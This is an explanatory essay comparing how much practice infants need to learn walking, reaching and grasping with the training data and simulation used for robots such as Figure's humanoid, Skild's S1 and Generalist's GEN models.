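Toddlers' walking practice is highly varied. Adolph and colleagues report that 30 to 50 percent of walks last only one to three steps, 73 percent of paths are curved, and most walks include some backward or sideways steps. Experienced walkers walk this way as much as beginners do, so poor control is not the only cause. Only about 40 percent of walks lead to a recognizable destination, so toddlers get much of their practice from wandering around.

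### Customs that change the age of walking

The way parents handle their babies may affect when the babies start walking, which would mean that walking depends on more than a maturing brain. In some African and Caribbean communities, caregivers stretch and exercise their babies and have them practice stepping. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes a comparison in which 29 infants from a Jamaican community with these customs tended to sit and walk earlier than 26 infants from outside it.

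Other customs delay motor development. Many families in Tajikistan keep babies in a gahvora, a cradle that binds the baby's body and limbs. For *The ties that bind* (2018), Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues filmed 146 mothers using one and confirmed that babies could hardly move in it, although the time they spent there varied greatly between families. A study of 269 Tajik infants, also described in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, found that they were late to sit, crawl and walk.

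Communities differ in many ways besides how they handle babies, so these comparisons don't prove that practice changes the age of walking. Experiments with random assignment provide better evidence. Adolph and colleagues cite experiments in which a few minutes a day of stepping practice or gentle posture training led infants to walk earlier.

But there is a limit to how early practice can get infants walking. *The development of walking* (1983) argues that practice can preserve newborn stepping and lead to earlier walking, but notes that infants in most societies rarely walk alone before about nine months. Lacquaniti and colleagues cite a comparison of 24 mammal species in which the time from conception to walking increased with adult brain size. The time their brains take to grow may therefore partly explain why foals walk early and babies walk late. The age at which infants begin walking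 is a poor measure of how much data they need to learn it, because they may spend some of the year waiting for their bodies and brains to be ready.

### Judging slopes again after learning to walk

Infants also have to learn what they can safely walk on. Adolph tested this on adjustable slopes and drop-offs, with an experimenter ready to catch the infant. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that experienced crawlers aged 12 months could tell safe slopes from risky ones to within two degrees. They crawled down the safe slopes and slid down, backed down, or avoided the risky ones.

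New walkers of the same age stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75 percent of trials and over a 90-centimeter drop on 50 percent. When experimenters placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell. A few weeks earlier, as crawlers, they had handled such slopes safely.

The crawlers had evidently learned what their bodies could do in one posture, rather than a general fact about steep slopes being dangerous, or at least they couldn't use such a fact once they were upright. Adolph (2008) argues that a fixed set of ways of moving would serve infants badly because so much around them keeps changing. Their bodies change too, and an infant can wake up nearly two centimeters taller than the day before. With experience, walkers learn to judge slopes as accurately as crawlers do, and can allow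 for a heavy pack or slippery shoes. Engineers face a similar problem when they move a trained network to a robot with different legs or motors.

### Practice in a simulator

Engineers can train a robot to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Unlike behavioral cloning, this doesn't require anyone to supply the correct movements. The network might receive the robot's joint angles and tilt many times a second and output a target angle for each joint. The reward might go up when the robot moves at the requested speed and down when it wastes energy or falls. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

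A robot that learns by falling soon breaks, so most of the practice usually takes place in a physics simulator. But simulated floors and motors never quite match real ones, and a network may come to rely on details that are wrong. Engineers therefore randomize the physics, giving each simulated robot slightly different friction, body weight, motor strength and delays. The network, π, learns to maximize

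J(π) = E_ξ [ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where r_t is the reward at time step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The symbol ξ stands for one random set of physical conditions, and E_ξ for the average over all of them, including the chance outcomes of each attempt. A gait that works only at one level of friction scores badly on this average. If the range of conditions is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation.

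Training in simulation was already working for real four-legged robots in 2021 and 2022. Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated robots at once, which learned to walk on flat ground in less than four minutes and on uneven ground in about 20. They then ran the resulting networks on a real robot. Takahiro Miki and colleagues used simulation to train a robot that completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

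Robots can learn to walk without a simulator or a huge amount of practice. In *DayDreamer*, also from 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real-world practice. The robot's experience was used to train a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and the network controlling the robot got further practice on those predictions. The robot had far less real-world practice than any infant gets, but its task was easier because four legs are much easier to balance on than two, the floor was flat and its body wasn't growing.

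### Robots trained on infants' paths

Growing bodies, different shoes and cluttered rooms give toddlers their own version of randomized physics. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) used simulated soccer robots to test whether the variety in toddlers' routes also helps. Controlling how an infant practices walking would be nearly impossible, because any practice a researcher added would be tiny compared with the thousands of steps the infant takes anyway.

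Researchers recorded 90 infants playing for 20 minutes each and turned the paths of 15 of them into an hour-long training course for a team of simulated soccer robots. Three other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares, and a fifth had no training. Each pair of teams then played 1,000 simulated matches. The infant-trained team won 2,888 of its 4,000 matches, drew 1,037 and lost 75. It beat the line-trained team by an average of 2.74 goals, but the square-trained team by only a quarter of a goal.

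These robots started with software that already gave them a slow, stable walk, so training adjusted 25 of its settings rather than teaching them to walk from nothing. Soccer requires frequent turns and stops, which are common in infants' paths and absent from a straight line. The first tournament also didn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of course length, since the infants' course lasted an hour and the straight-line course about 90 seconds.

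The second tournament was a fairer test. Ossmy and colleagues divided the other 75 infants into five groups of 15 with similar paths and trained one team on each group's paths. The winning team, which won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54, had trained on paths that were relatively varied in every respect the researchers measured. Each of the other teams had trained on paths with little variety in at least one respect. This supports the idea that an hour of varied practice can be more useful than an hour of regular steps, though it doesn't prove that wandering makes infants better walkers.

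### Figure's controller and Skild's soccer player

More recent humanoid robots combine simulation with recordings of people. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robotics company Figure, describes System 0, a network that controls the company's humanoid's whole body and keeps it balanced while other networks decide what the robot should do in a kitchen. Figure converted over 1,000 hours of human motion to the robot's joints. The network learned to reproduce these movements without falling, entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomized physics.

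Figure used the recordings as a guide, so it didn't have to design separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. The network is small, with 10 million parameters, and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

The recordings amount to only about 0.27 infant waking years, but the robot also practiced in simulation. Figure doesn't give the total length of that practice. If all 200,000 simulated robots ran at once in real time, they would accumulate an infant waking year of experience in about 66 seconds.

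Skild AI, another robotics company, reported a much larger total in September 2026. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) says the company's S1 model learned soccer by playing against recent versions of itself for more than 140 simulated years. In this stage the model's only objective was to score goals, but it learned to shield the ball, tackle, get past defenders and recover from falls. Skild says the model can also play on a real humanoid robot, against people or other robots.

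Before those 140 years began, Skild had pretrained the model and then taught it to dribble and kick in drills that used human movements as a reference and had their own rewards. So, as Humanoids Daily points out, the model did not learn soccer without human guidance.

Counted around the clock, 140 years is about 1.23 million hours, or 336 infant waking years. That is more than twice the length of the recordings used to train GEN-1, though the two can't be compared as amounts of information. The total also covers more than learning to walk, since no toddler can play soccer like this. Skild hasn't said how long the training took or how much computing power it used.

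### Why so much practice didn't take long

The time needed to gather experience depends on how many learners work at once and how fast they go:

waiting time = H / (N × s)

H is the number of hours of experience needed, N is the number of robots or people producing it, and s is their speed compared with real time. At real-time speed, 200,000 simulated robots would produce Skild's 1.23 million hours in about six hours. A hundred people who each recorded 2,000 hours a year would need about six years. An infant has one body, which can't run faster than real time, so a child who needed that much practice to walk couldn't get it in a lifetime.

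Simulation worked so well for walking because a robot's legs are stiff parts of known size and weight that usually touch the world only at the feet. A simulator can therefore predict fairly well how they will move, and randomizing the simulated physics can make up for much of the remaining error. A basic walking network can also work from joint angles and tilt, which are much easier to simulate than realistic camera images.

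Success at walking is also easy to measure. A program can check whether a robot is upright and moving in the right direction, so nobody has to judge each attempt, and it can instantly put a fallen robot back on its feet. Much the same walking skill works in a kitchen, a warehouse or a park, whereas a robot that can fold a shirt still has to learn to open a jar.

The formula leaves out the years engineers spent building fast simulators and working out which rewards and random variations to use. Their work is also part of the robots' head start, just as the newborn's stepping rhythm is part of the infant's. But once a good simulator exists, a robot's need for a few hundred times as much practice as a child may add only hours or days to its training time.

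Where no good simulator exists, the same need for data can be a serious obstacle. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* estimates that collecting 100 trillion recordings would take years even if everyone on Earth helped. With about eight billion people, that is 12,500 recordings each. Skild has a commercial interest in promoting simulation, and nobody knows whether robots need anything like that many recordings. Still, simulators have so far helped less with hand skills, which involve many small contacts with objects that slip and deform.

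## Learning to reach and grasp

Babies practice hand skills on real objects, including many that slip and deform. By their first birthday, most can pick up a pea between finger and thumb. They start moving their arms and hands before birth, so any estimate of how much practice this grasp takes depends on which movements are counted.

### From the grasp reflex to the pincer grip

In the grasp reflex, newborns close their fingers around anything that presses on the palm. Their arms also respond to what they see. In 1982 the Swedish psychologist Claes von Hofsten reported that newborns' hands came closer to a slowly moving object when the babies were looking at it than when they weren't, though they rarely got hold of it. Researchers disagree about whether to call this reaching, because some earlier attempts to find aimed reaching in newborns had failed. If von Hofsten is right, babies start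 with at least a tendency to move the arm in roughly the right direction.

In 2003 Patricia Wallace and Ian Whishaw described "hand babbling" in infants aged one to five months, who moved their fingers separately and made pinching shapes without holding anything. For *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment* (2018), DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues filmed four infants weekly from about three weeks of age until they could control their heads, at 9 to 13 weeks. In most five-minute sessions, the infants touched their own bodies and the floor up to 200 times, or 40 times a minute.

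When a baby's hand touches its face, the baby feels the touch in both the hand and the face at once, as *Fetal Origin of Sensorimotor Behavior* points out. The baby also feels where its arm is, so each touch could help it link an arm position to a place on the body. However, thousands of such touches don't seem to be enough for the baby to learn these links fully. DiMercurio and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-month-olds who wore a small vibrating buzzer on one part of the body moved more all over instead of reaching for it.

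Infants usually make their first successful reaches at about three to five months. Esther Thelen and colleagues reported in 1993 that the four infants they followed first reached at 12 to 22 weeks. Infants who flapped their arms vigorously had to slow them down, while quieter infants had to produce enough force to lift an arm toward a toy. One ready-made reaching movement would not have suited them all, so this is good evidence against an inborn program for reaching, though not against an inborn urge to get hold of things.

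Babies don't need to watch their hands to reach for and grasp things. In 1993, Rachel Clifton and colleagues found that infants began to touch and grasp glowing or noisy objects in the dark at about the same age as they did in the light. In the dark, they must have been guiding their arms largely by feel.

Reaching improves quickly after that. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reports that six-month-olds start reaching for a moving object before it comes within range, and that infants of seven or eight months adjust how wide they open their hand as they reach for an object. Six-month-olds also scratch rough objects more than smooth ones and squeeze soft objects more than hard ones, according to *Infant Object Manipulation and Play* (Tamis-LeMonda and Lockman).

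Infants begin to grip objects between finger and thumb near the end of the first year. This requires control of single fingers, which depends on the pyramidal tract, a nerve pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord that matures gradually over the first two years. As with walking, when infants develop this grip depends partly on how fast their nervous systems mature.

### Twitches during sleep

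Babies may do some of this practice in their sleep. Newborns sleep up to 16 hours a day and spend half of that time in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, according to *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep*. That is about as much time as they spend awake. During REM sleep, their bodies twitch all over, including the limbs.

Until recently, most researchers regarded twitches as by-products of dreaming, as *The Case of the Disappearing Spindle Burst* recounts. The neuroscientist Mark Blumberg and his colleagues changed that view by tracing what twitches do in rat pups. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* describes how the red nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, sends a command to the spinal cord, a leg or paw jerks, and the resulting sensation travels back to the brain. In young pups, twitches set off bursts of brain activity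 more readily than waking movements do.

The other muscles are slack during a twitch, so the brain can send one command and feel what moved. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* reports that 74 percent of the neurons recorded in the motor cortex responded to twitches in 12-day-old rats, and 24 percent in 24-day-old rats. A rat's brain at ten days is about as mature as a human newborn's, so the higher share comes at roughly the stage when a baby would be learning which command moves which limb.

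The evidence that twitches shape the brain comes mainly from rats. Human babies twitch in non-REM sleep as well as REM sleep, which researchers haven't reported in other mammals. If Blumberg is right about babies too, counting only their 3,650 waking hours leaves out a lot of data about the body. Robots don't need to learn how their arms are built, because engineers supply the length of every segment and the position of every joint.

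### How many hours infants spend handling things

Orit Herzberg, Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed 40 infants aged 13, 18 or 23 months at home in New York. The infants spent 60 percent of the time moving objects with their hands, according to *Let Babies Play!* (2021), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development. They played with boxes, remote controls and cabinet doors as much as with toys. Healio's *Active exuberant play helps infants develop cognitive social skills* (2021) reports that the median burst of activity lasted 9.8 seconds.

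These infants were too old for an estimate of the first year, and they were free to play at home. Franchak, Ford and colleagues (2026) sampled ordinary days instead in *Infants' Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration*. At random times, they texted the caregivers of 58 infants aged four to seven months and 62 aged 10 to 13 months to ask what the infant was doing and whether it was holding anything.

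The younger infants held something during 36 percent of playtime and 24 percent of mealtimes, and the older ones during 45 percent of playtime and 51 percent of mealtimes. Both groups held something for about 28 percent of the time they spent on errands. Averaged over all waking time, this comes to 25 percent for the younger infants and 38 percent for the older ones, assuming they held nothing during other activities, such as baths and books.

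The estimate below also assumes that infants are awake for ten hours a day and handle nothing before four months. It uses the younger group's rate from four to eight months, the average of the two groups' rates from eight to ten months, and the older group's rate from ten months on.

| Age | Waking hours | Share spent holding something | Hours of handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth to 4 months | 1,217 | 0% | 0 |
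| 4 to 8 months | 1,217 | 25% | 304 |
| 8 to 10 months | 608 | 31.5% | 192 |
| 10 to 12 months | 608 | 38% | 231 |
| Total | 3,650 | 20% | 727 |

The estimate of about 730 hours is probably a little low, because babies also hold things in the bath and are awake for closer to 11 hours a day by six months. Using Herzberg's 60 percent from four months onward would double the total to 1,460 hours, but that is surely too high, because babies don't play all day.

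Generalist's GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of recorded activity, about 685 times the lower estimate of the time infants spend handling things and 342 times the higher one. Both figures exceed the original factor of 137 because they count only infants' handling time, while nearly all of GEN-1's hours involve handling. Repetition doesn't make up the difference. If every burst of handling lasted the median 9.8 seconds, the lower estimate of 730 hours would contain about 268,000 bursts. The real number is probably lower, because a few long bursts would raise the average above the median.

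### Sticky mittens

If infants learn so much from handling things, giving them that experience early should speed up their learning. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues put mittens covered in soft Velcro on infants of three to four months, who couldn't yet grasp, and gave them toys covered in the matching hooks, so that a swat was enough to pick up a toy. The infants practiced with their parents for ten minutes a day over two weeks. In a four-minute test afterward, they reached seven times on average, compared with five for untrained infants. They also looked at the toys from the training for 68 seconds, compared with 33.

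Needham had tested the infants only after training, and the untrained group had received no extra play or attention. In 2010 Klaus Libertus and Needham added a comparison group who only watched as their parents moved the toys for them. Time spent reaching and grasping rose from 12 to 30 percent in the mittens group and from 5 to 12 percent in the comparison group. When Libertus and colleagues saw the infants again at 15 months, the mittens group held a toy for 56 percent of the time and the comparison group for 32 percent.

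van den Berg and Gredebäck noticed a problem with these results. The mittens group had been reaching more than twice as much as the watchers before training began, so those infants might have stayed ahead without any mittens. Later experiments also disagreed. One found no benefit right after training but better grasping two months later. Another compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones, which let infants touch a toy but not pick it up. Both groups improved, but only those with ordinary mittens ended up reaching significantly more than infants with no training, as *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* reports.

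van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, then ran a larger test with 96 Swedish three-month-olds, having published their plan in advance. They assigned 32 infants at random to sticky mittens, 32 to watching and 32 to no training, and used motion sensors on the thumb and index finger to record how the hand moved. All three groups reached more after two weeks, by about the same amount. The parents in the mittens group managed about 90 minutes of training on average instead of the intended 140, but looking only at infants with at least an hour of training made no difference. Libertus had coauthored the main positive result, which makes it harder to blame the failure on skeptics doing the training badly.

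The mittens seem to have a greater effect on what infants understand about other people. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds just 200 seconds with the mittens. The infants then watched someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers swapped the toys' positions. Trained infants looked longer when the person reached for the other toy than when the person reached for the same toy in its new place, which suggests they saw the toy as the goal. Infants who hadn't yet trained didn't show this difference.

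Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies with effects of this kind and regard them as much stronger evidence than the studies of reaching. The effects can be narrow. In one experiment, they disappeared when the person reached for toys not used in the training.

Researchers also disagree about what the mittens add. Amy Skerry and colleagues found that infants who had used them expected a person to reach for an object by a direct route. They suggested that infants already have an abstract idea of efficient action but can't apply it until they can recognize the goal of a reach. Shari Liu and colleagues later found the same expectation in infants who had never worn the mittens, although it was stronger in those who had, and proposed that infants might learn it by watching others. On either account, 200 seconds of training is too short to build an understanding of goals from nothing,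 so it must have built on something the infants already had. For reaching itself, even two weeks of extra practice added little or nothing to what infants were learning anyway.

### Robot-arm farms and the Rubik's cube

In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported that up to 14 robot arms had practiced picking household objects out of bins for two months. Each arm had a camera and, after closing its gripper, checked whether it was holding anything. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts in about 3,000 robot-hours, roughly three times the 268,000 bursts of handling in a baby's first year. The neural network trained on these attempts learned one skill, lifting things with a two-fingered gripper.

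OpenAI used simulation instead, and in 2019 it showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A standard algorithm chose the moves, and a network trained in a simulator with randomized physics controlled the hand. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or 31,200 infant waking years, but the hand solved only about 20 percent of the hardest scrambles. Robots learned to walk by the same method, but this single skill took far more practice and was less reliable.

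Networks that copy people have largely replaced both approaches. Pretraining on images and text helps these networks recognize what they see. Demonstrations supply the right movements, which an arm practicing alone has to discover. Practicing alone also requires an automatic check for success, which is easy for a grasp and much harder for a folded shirt. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said that progress came faster in fields where data was plentiful. Engineers still use reinforcement learning, but now often to improve a network that has already learned from people.

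### What the fingertips report

When infants practice reaching and grasping, they get touch information that most robot demonstrations don't record. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) cites 1979 research that found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

Human skin has several kinds of touch receptors. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Pacinian corpuscles, which lie deeper in the skin, also detect vibrations, and Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect the arm's position and how hard it is pulling.

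Cameras capture almost none of this, so it is missing from video and from most handheld-gripper recordings. Teleoperation usually adds little, because the robot's fingers have few sensors.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded iRobot, illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

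The demonstration partly supports both sides. Losing touch in a small area of skin made an easy task hard, but she did light the match. However, she could still feel the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with normal fingertips, and a robot trained only on video of her would have neither advantage.

### Whether video is enough

Brooks aims his argument at companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach humanoids manual skills mainly from video of people. They reasoned that since networks had learned to recognize speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data, networks should be able to learn dexterity the same way.

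Brooks replies that none of those networks started from truly raw data. Speech systems usually cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands. Image networks receive pixels laid out as a picture, and many also use convolution. Language models receive text already divided into common word fragments. Much of this preparation comes from technologies such as telephones, cameras and writing, which people developed to send sounds, pictures and words over long distances. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect.

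He also doubts that they are teaching the right thing. Most robot networks choose an action from the current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan, such as opening the matchbox, pinching a match and turning it around, and use touch to adjust each step.

Brooks's historical argument is weaker than his evidence about hands. Vision transformers matched newborn chicks at recognizing objects without using convolution, so engineers need to build in less structure than he suggests. But these models still depend on cameras, and touch has no widely used equivalent. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

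The most direct counterargument is that some robots do useful work without touch. Physical Intelligence's π0 receives camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint angles, and it has folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. When an object slips, the network can detect the movement in the camera images and try again.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had already explained why tasks like folding suit such robots. Folding a towel takes only a simple pinch and little force, a camera can show whether the grip has held, and an error of a centimeter or more does no harm. He proposed 15 harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence took up the challenge with a newer model that also had no sense of touch. Its robots turned a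 sock inside out, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan, though not on every attempt.

I would take this as showing that cameras can replace more touch than Brooks expected.

It doesn't show that cameras can replace touch entirely, because those robots used simple two-fingered grippers, which are easier to coordinate than a hand. Cameras also help least when they can't see the object, such as when the hand covers it or when somebody feels for a key at the bottom of a bag. In 2023 Zhao-Heng Yin and colleagues had a robot hand rotate objects without seeing them, using 16 cheap sensors that reported only whether something was touching them. Even crude touch sensing can evidently be useful, which is encouraging for engineers, who can't hope to copy the human hand's 17,000 receptors.

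Some researchers are trying to record touch along with movement. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about ten centimeters from the wearer's own. When the wearer's fingers move, the robot's fingers move with them, and sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record each contact. The wearer feels some of the force through the joints, but the device doesn't reproduce sensations on the skin.

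In October 2025, a month after Brooks's essay, Figure, one of the companies he criticized, announced a new humanoid. Figure says the robot's fingertip sensors can detect a force of about three grams. Sensors like these will add touch to what robots record from now on, but the video that companies have already collected will still lack it.

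## Generalist's robot models, trained on recorded manipulation

Like the companies Brooks criticized, Generalist trains its robots on recordings of people, who mainly use simple two-fingered grippers. Between November 2025 and August 2026 it announced three models, GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5. Its stock of data nearly doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1, while it kept the same basic method of recording people at work and training a network to predict their movements. Comparing the models can therefore help show how much training a robot needs for each new task as its general experience grows.

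### Scaling studies from 2024

Academic researchers had already measured how robot skills improve with data. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a group at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers separately varied the number of objects, places and demonstrations.

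The networks scored over 0.8 out of 1 on new objects in the same room after training with eight objects, and over 0.9 after training with 32. New rooms were harder than new objects. Scores improved roughly as a power law in the number of objects or places, but repeated demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. The researchers therefore recommended recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Robots trained on this data succeeded about 90 percent of the time with new objects in new places.

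Each of these networks learned only one task and began with a vision network that other researchers had pretrained on images. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, also reported power laws. Generalist overlooked this work when it later wrote that GEN-0 was the first to show that scaling laws exist in robotics. GEN-0 did add a much larger dataset and a single pretrained network that engineers could adapt to many tasks.

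### GEN-0 and the models that stopped improving

Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of manipulation and compared networks of several sizes. On a long task held out of training, prediction error soon stopped falling for networks with 1 billion parameters, even with more training, but kept falling for those with 6 and 7 billion. Generalist calls the stalling "ossification", a term from research on language models, where researchers had seen it in networks of only about 10 million parameters.

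Generalist suggests that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning does. This may be true, but the comparison is loose because the networks differed in what they processed and how much data they had. Figure's System 0 keeps a humanoid balanced with 10 million parameters, so the minimum size evidently depends on the task. The stalling matters for estimates of how much data robots need, because anyone who tested only small networks might wrongly conclude that more data had stopped helping.

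To fit its scaling law, Generalist pretrained copies of the network on different amounts of data and then post-trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining lowered the error on all 16. For clothes handling, which includes buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace, the company used the fitted curve to predict the error after a billion recorded movements. But its announcement doesn't include D_c and α, the constants that determine how much data a given improvement takes, so outsiders can't check the prediction or work out how much data it would take to halve the error.

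Generalist also compared the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging. After post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99 percent in some cases, came from full pretraining followed by post-training on more than 550 hours of task data.

The evidence for Generalist's claim that quality and diversity matter more than volume is weaker. The company published results for eight pretraining datasets from outside partners, some with set tasks and others where people did whatever they liked. The average errors differed by less than 5 percent within each of three groups of test tasks. Generalist didn't give the datasets' sizes, so these results can't show how much volume matters. The Tsinghua group's experiments are better evidence for diversity, because the group varied it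 separately from the number of demonstrations.

### Why a lower prediction error can mean a worse robot

Most of GEN-0's results measure prediction error, which can be misleading. If half the people in a dataset reach around the left side of a cup (−1) and half around the right (+1), a network that always predicts the midpoint, 0, knocks over the cup but has an average squared error of only 1. A network that always predicts −1 goes around it, but is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2.

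The Tsinghua group found that this kind of error often didn't match performance on real robots, so it had people score the robots instead. Generalist added a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a network for proposing movements unlike what people did but doesn't require it to reproduce every alternative. The two measures can rank datasets differently. In all three groups of tasks, combining two kinds of data from one partner led to higher prediction error than using either kind alone, but lower reverse KL divergence.

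### GEN-1 and one hour of robot data

GEN-1 came five months after GEN-0 and was pretrained on over 500,000 hours of data. It needed about one hour of robot data for each task that Generalist presented. The table shows success rates, in percent, for the three tasks on which the company compared its models.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
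| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The rise from 19 to 64 percent is the clearest measure of what pretraining contributes, because the first column shows a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. The further rise to 99 percent has several possible causes, because GEN-1 had more data, improved pretraining, reinforcement learning, a new form of human guidance and a different way of running the network on the robot.

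A rough calculation suggests that the extra data can't account for all of the improvement. If the exponent α were 0.1 or 0.2, the values used for illustration earlier, increasing the data from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would lower the prediction error by only about 6 or 12 percent, whereas the failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. The calculation isn't conclusive, because a small drop in error might still prevent many failures in a task with dozens of movements.

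One robot folded boxes more than 200 times in a row without help, and another packed blocks more than 1,800 times. A robot that was exactly 99 percent reliable would complete 200 tasks in a row about 13 percent of the time and 1,800 practically never, so the block-packing robot must have been considerably more reliable than that.

But Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 percent on everything the company has tried. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether GEN-1 reached that level on nearly all of its tasks, half of them or a fifth. It also points out that box folding is the only task with a direct comparison to a rival's robot. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's π0 took about 34. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but a later Physical Intelligence model folded varied clothes in an unfamiliar home,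 which is arguably harder.

Generalist pretrained GEN-1 almost entirely on recordings of physical activity. In *Beyond World Models* (2026), the company says it trained about 99 percent of the network's parameters from scratch. Most comparable robot models, including π0, start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet.

### How GEN-1.5 uses a single demonstration

GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task without further training. Its 30-second memory normally holds the latest camera images, other sensor readings and the positions of the robot's arms. The network uses these to predict what the arms should do next.

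To show the network a task, a person spends 3 to 12 seconds demonstrating it with a pair of handheld grippers, for example by unzipping a pencil case. An operator then puts the recording, including the grippers' movements, into the network's 30-second memory. The rest of the memory fills with what the robot is currently seeing and doing. The network's parameters don't change, and it still predicts the next movement, but because its memory now contains an example of a zipper being opened, the most likely continuation is to open the one in front of the robot.

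The robot succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of wallets. When Generalist instead trained the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, ten training steps raised the average success rate to 83 percent. On one held-out task, the robot succeeded 66.5 percent of the time after one training step on one minute of data. The company says earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps.

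The robot can also combine demonstrations. After the operator loaded its memory with separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and removing money, the robot did one and then the other. It produced the movements in between itself, including changes of grip that appeared in neither recording.

Generalist didn't train the network to use demonstrations in this way, and isn't sure why it can. The pretraining recordings were continuous, with no sudden jumps from a demonstration to a different scene. One possible explanation is that physical work is repetitive. A person who has just packed one phone often packs another, so a network trained on such recordings gets a lot of practice at using one example to predict the next. The roboticist Chris Paxton writes in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that other developers have often had to train this ability deliberately.

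It is hard to say how much experience GEN-1.5 needed for this. Generalist hasn't announced the total hours of data or the network's size, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Pretraining ran for more than eight months, and the company changed the network's design and training methods during that time.

The number of hours of distinct recordings may also understate how much data the network processed in training. GEN-0's training system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours. At that rate, 240 days of training would cover 14.4 million hours, or about 29 passes through half a million hours. Generalist hasn't said how often GEN-1.5 repeated its data.

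### What infants copy

Researchers still disagree about whether very young infants can imitate adults. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants 12 to 21 days old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue or opened their mouth. Babies can't see their own faces, so this would require an inborn link between how a movement looks and how it feels. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly between one and nine weeks of age and found no reliable copying. Meltzoff and others objected to the 2016 study's methods.

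The evidence for imitation in older infants is much stronger. In an experiment Meltzoff published in 1988, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and touch a box with their forehead, which made it light up. The infants weren't allowed to touch the box until a week later. Eight of the 12 who had seen the demonstration then touched it with their foreheads, and none of the 24 who hadn't seen it did.

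The infants' task was harder than GEN-1.5's in some ways. They had to remember the action for a week, while GEN-1.5's demonstration has to stay in a 30-second memory. They also had to work out how to move their own bodies by watching someone else's. GEN-1.5 usually gets a recording made with grippers like the robot's, which includes the grippers' exact movements. Generalist reports that the robot can sometimes copy a person's bare hands seen through its own cameras, but gives no success rate.

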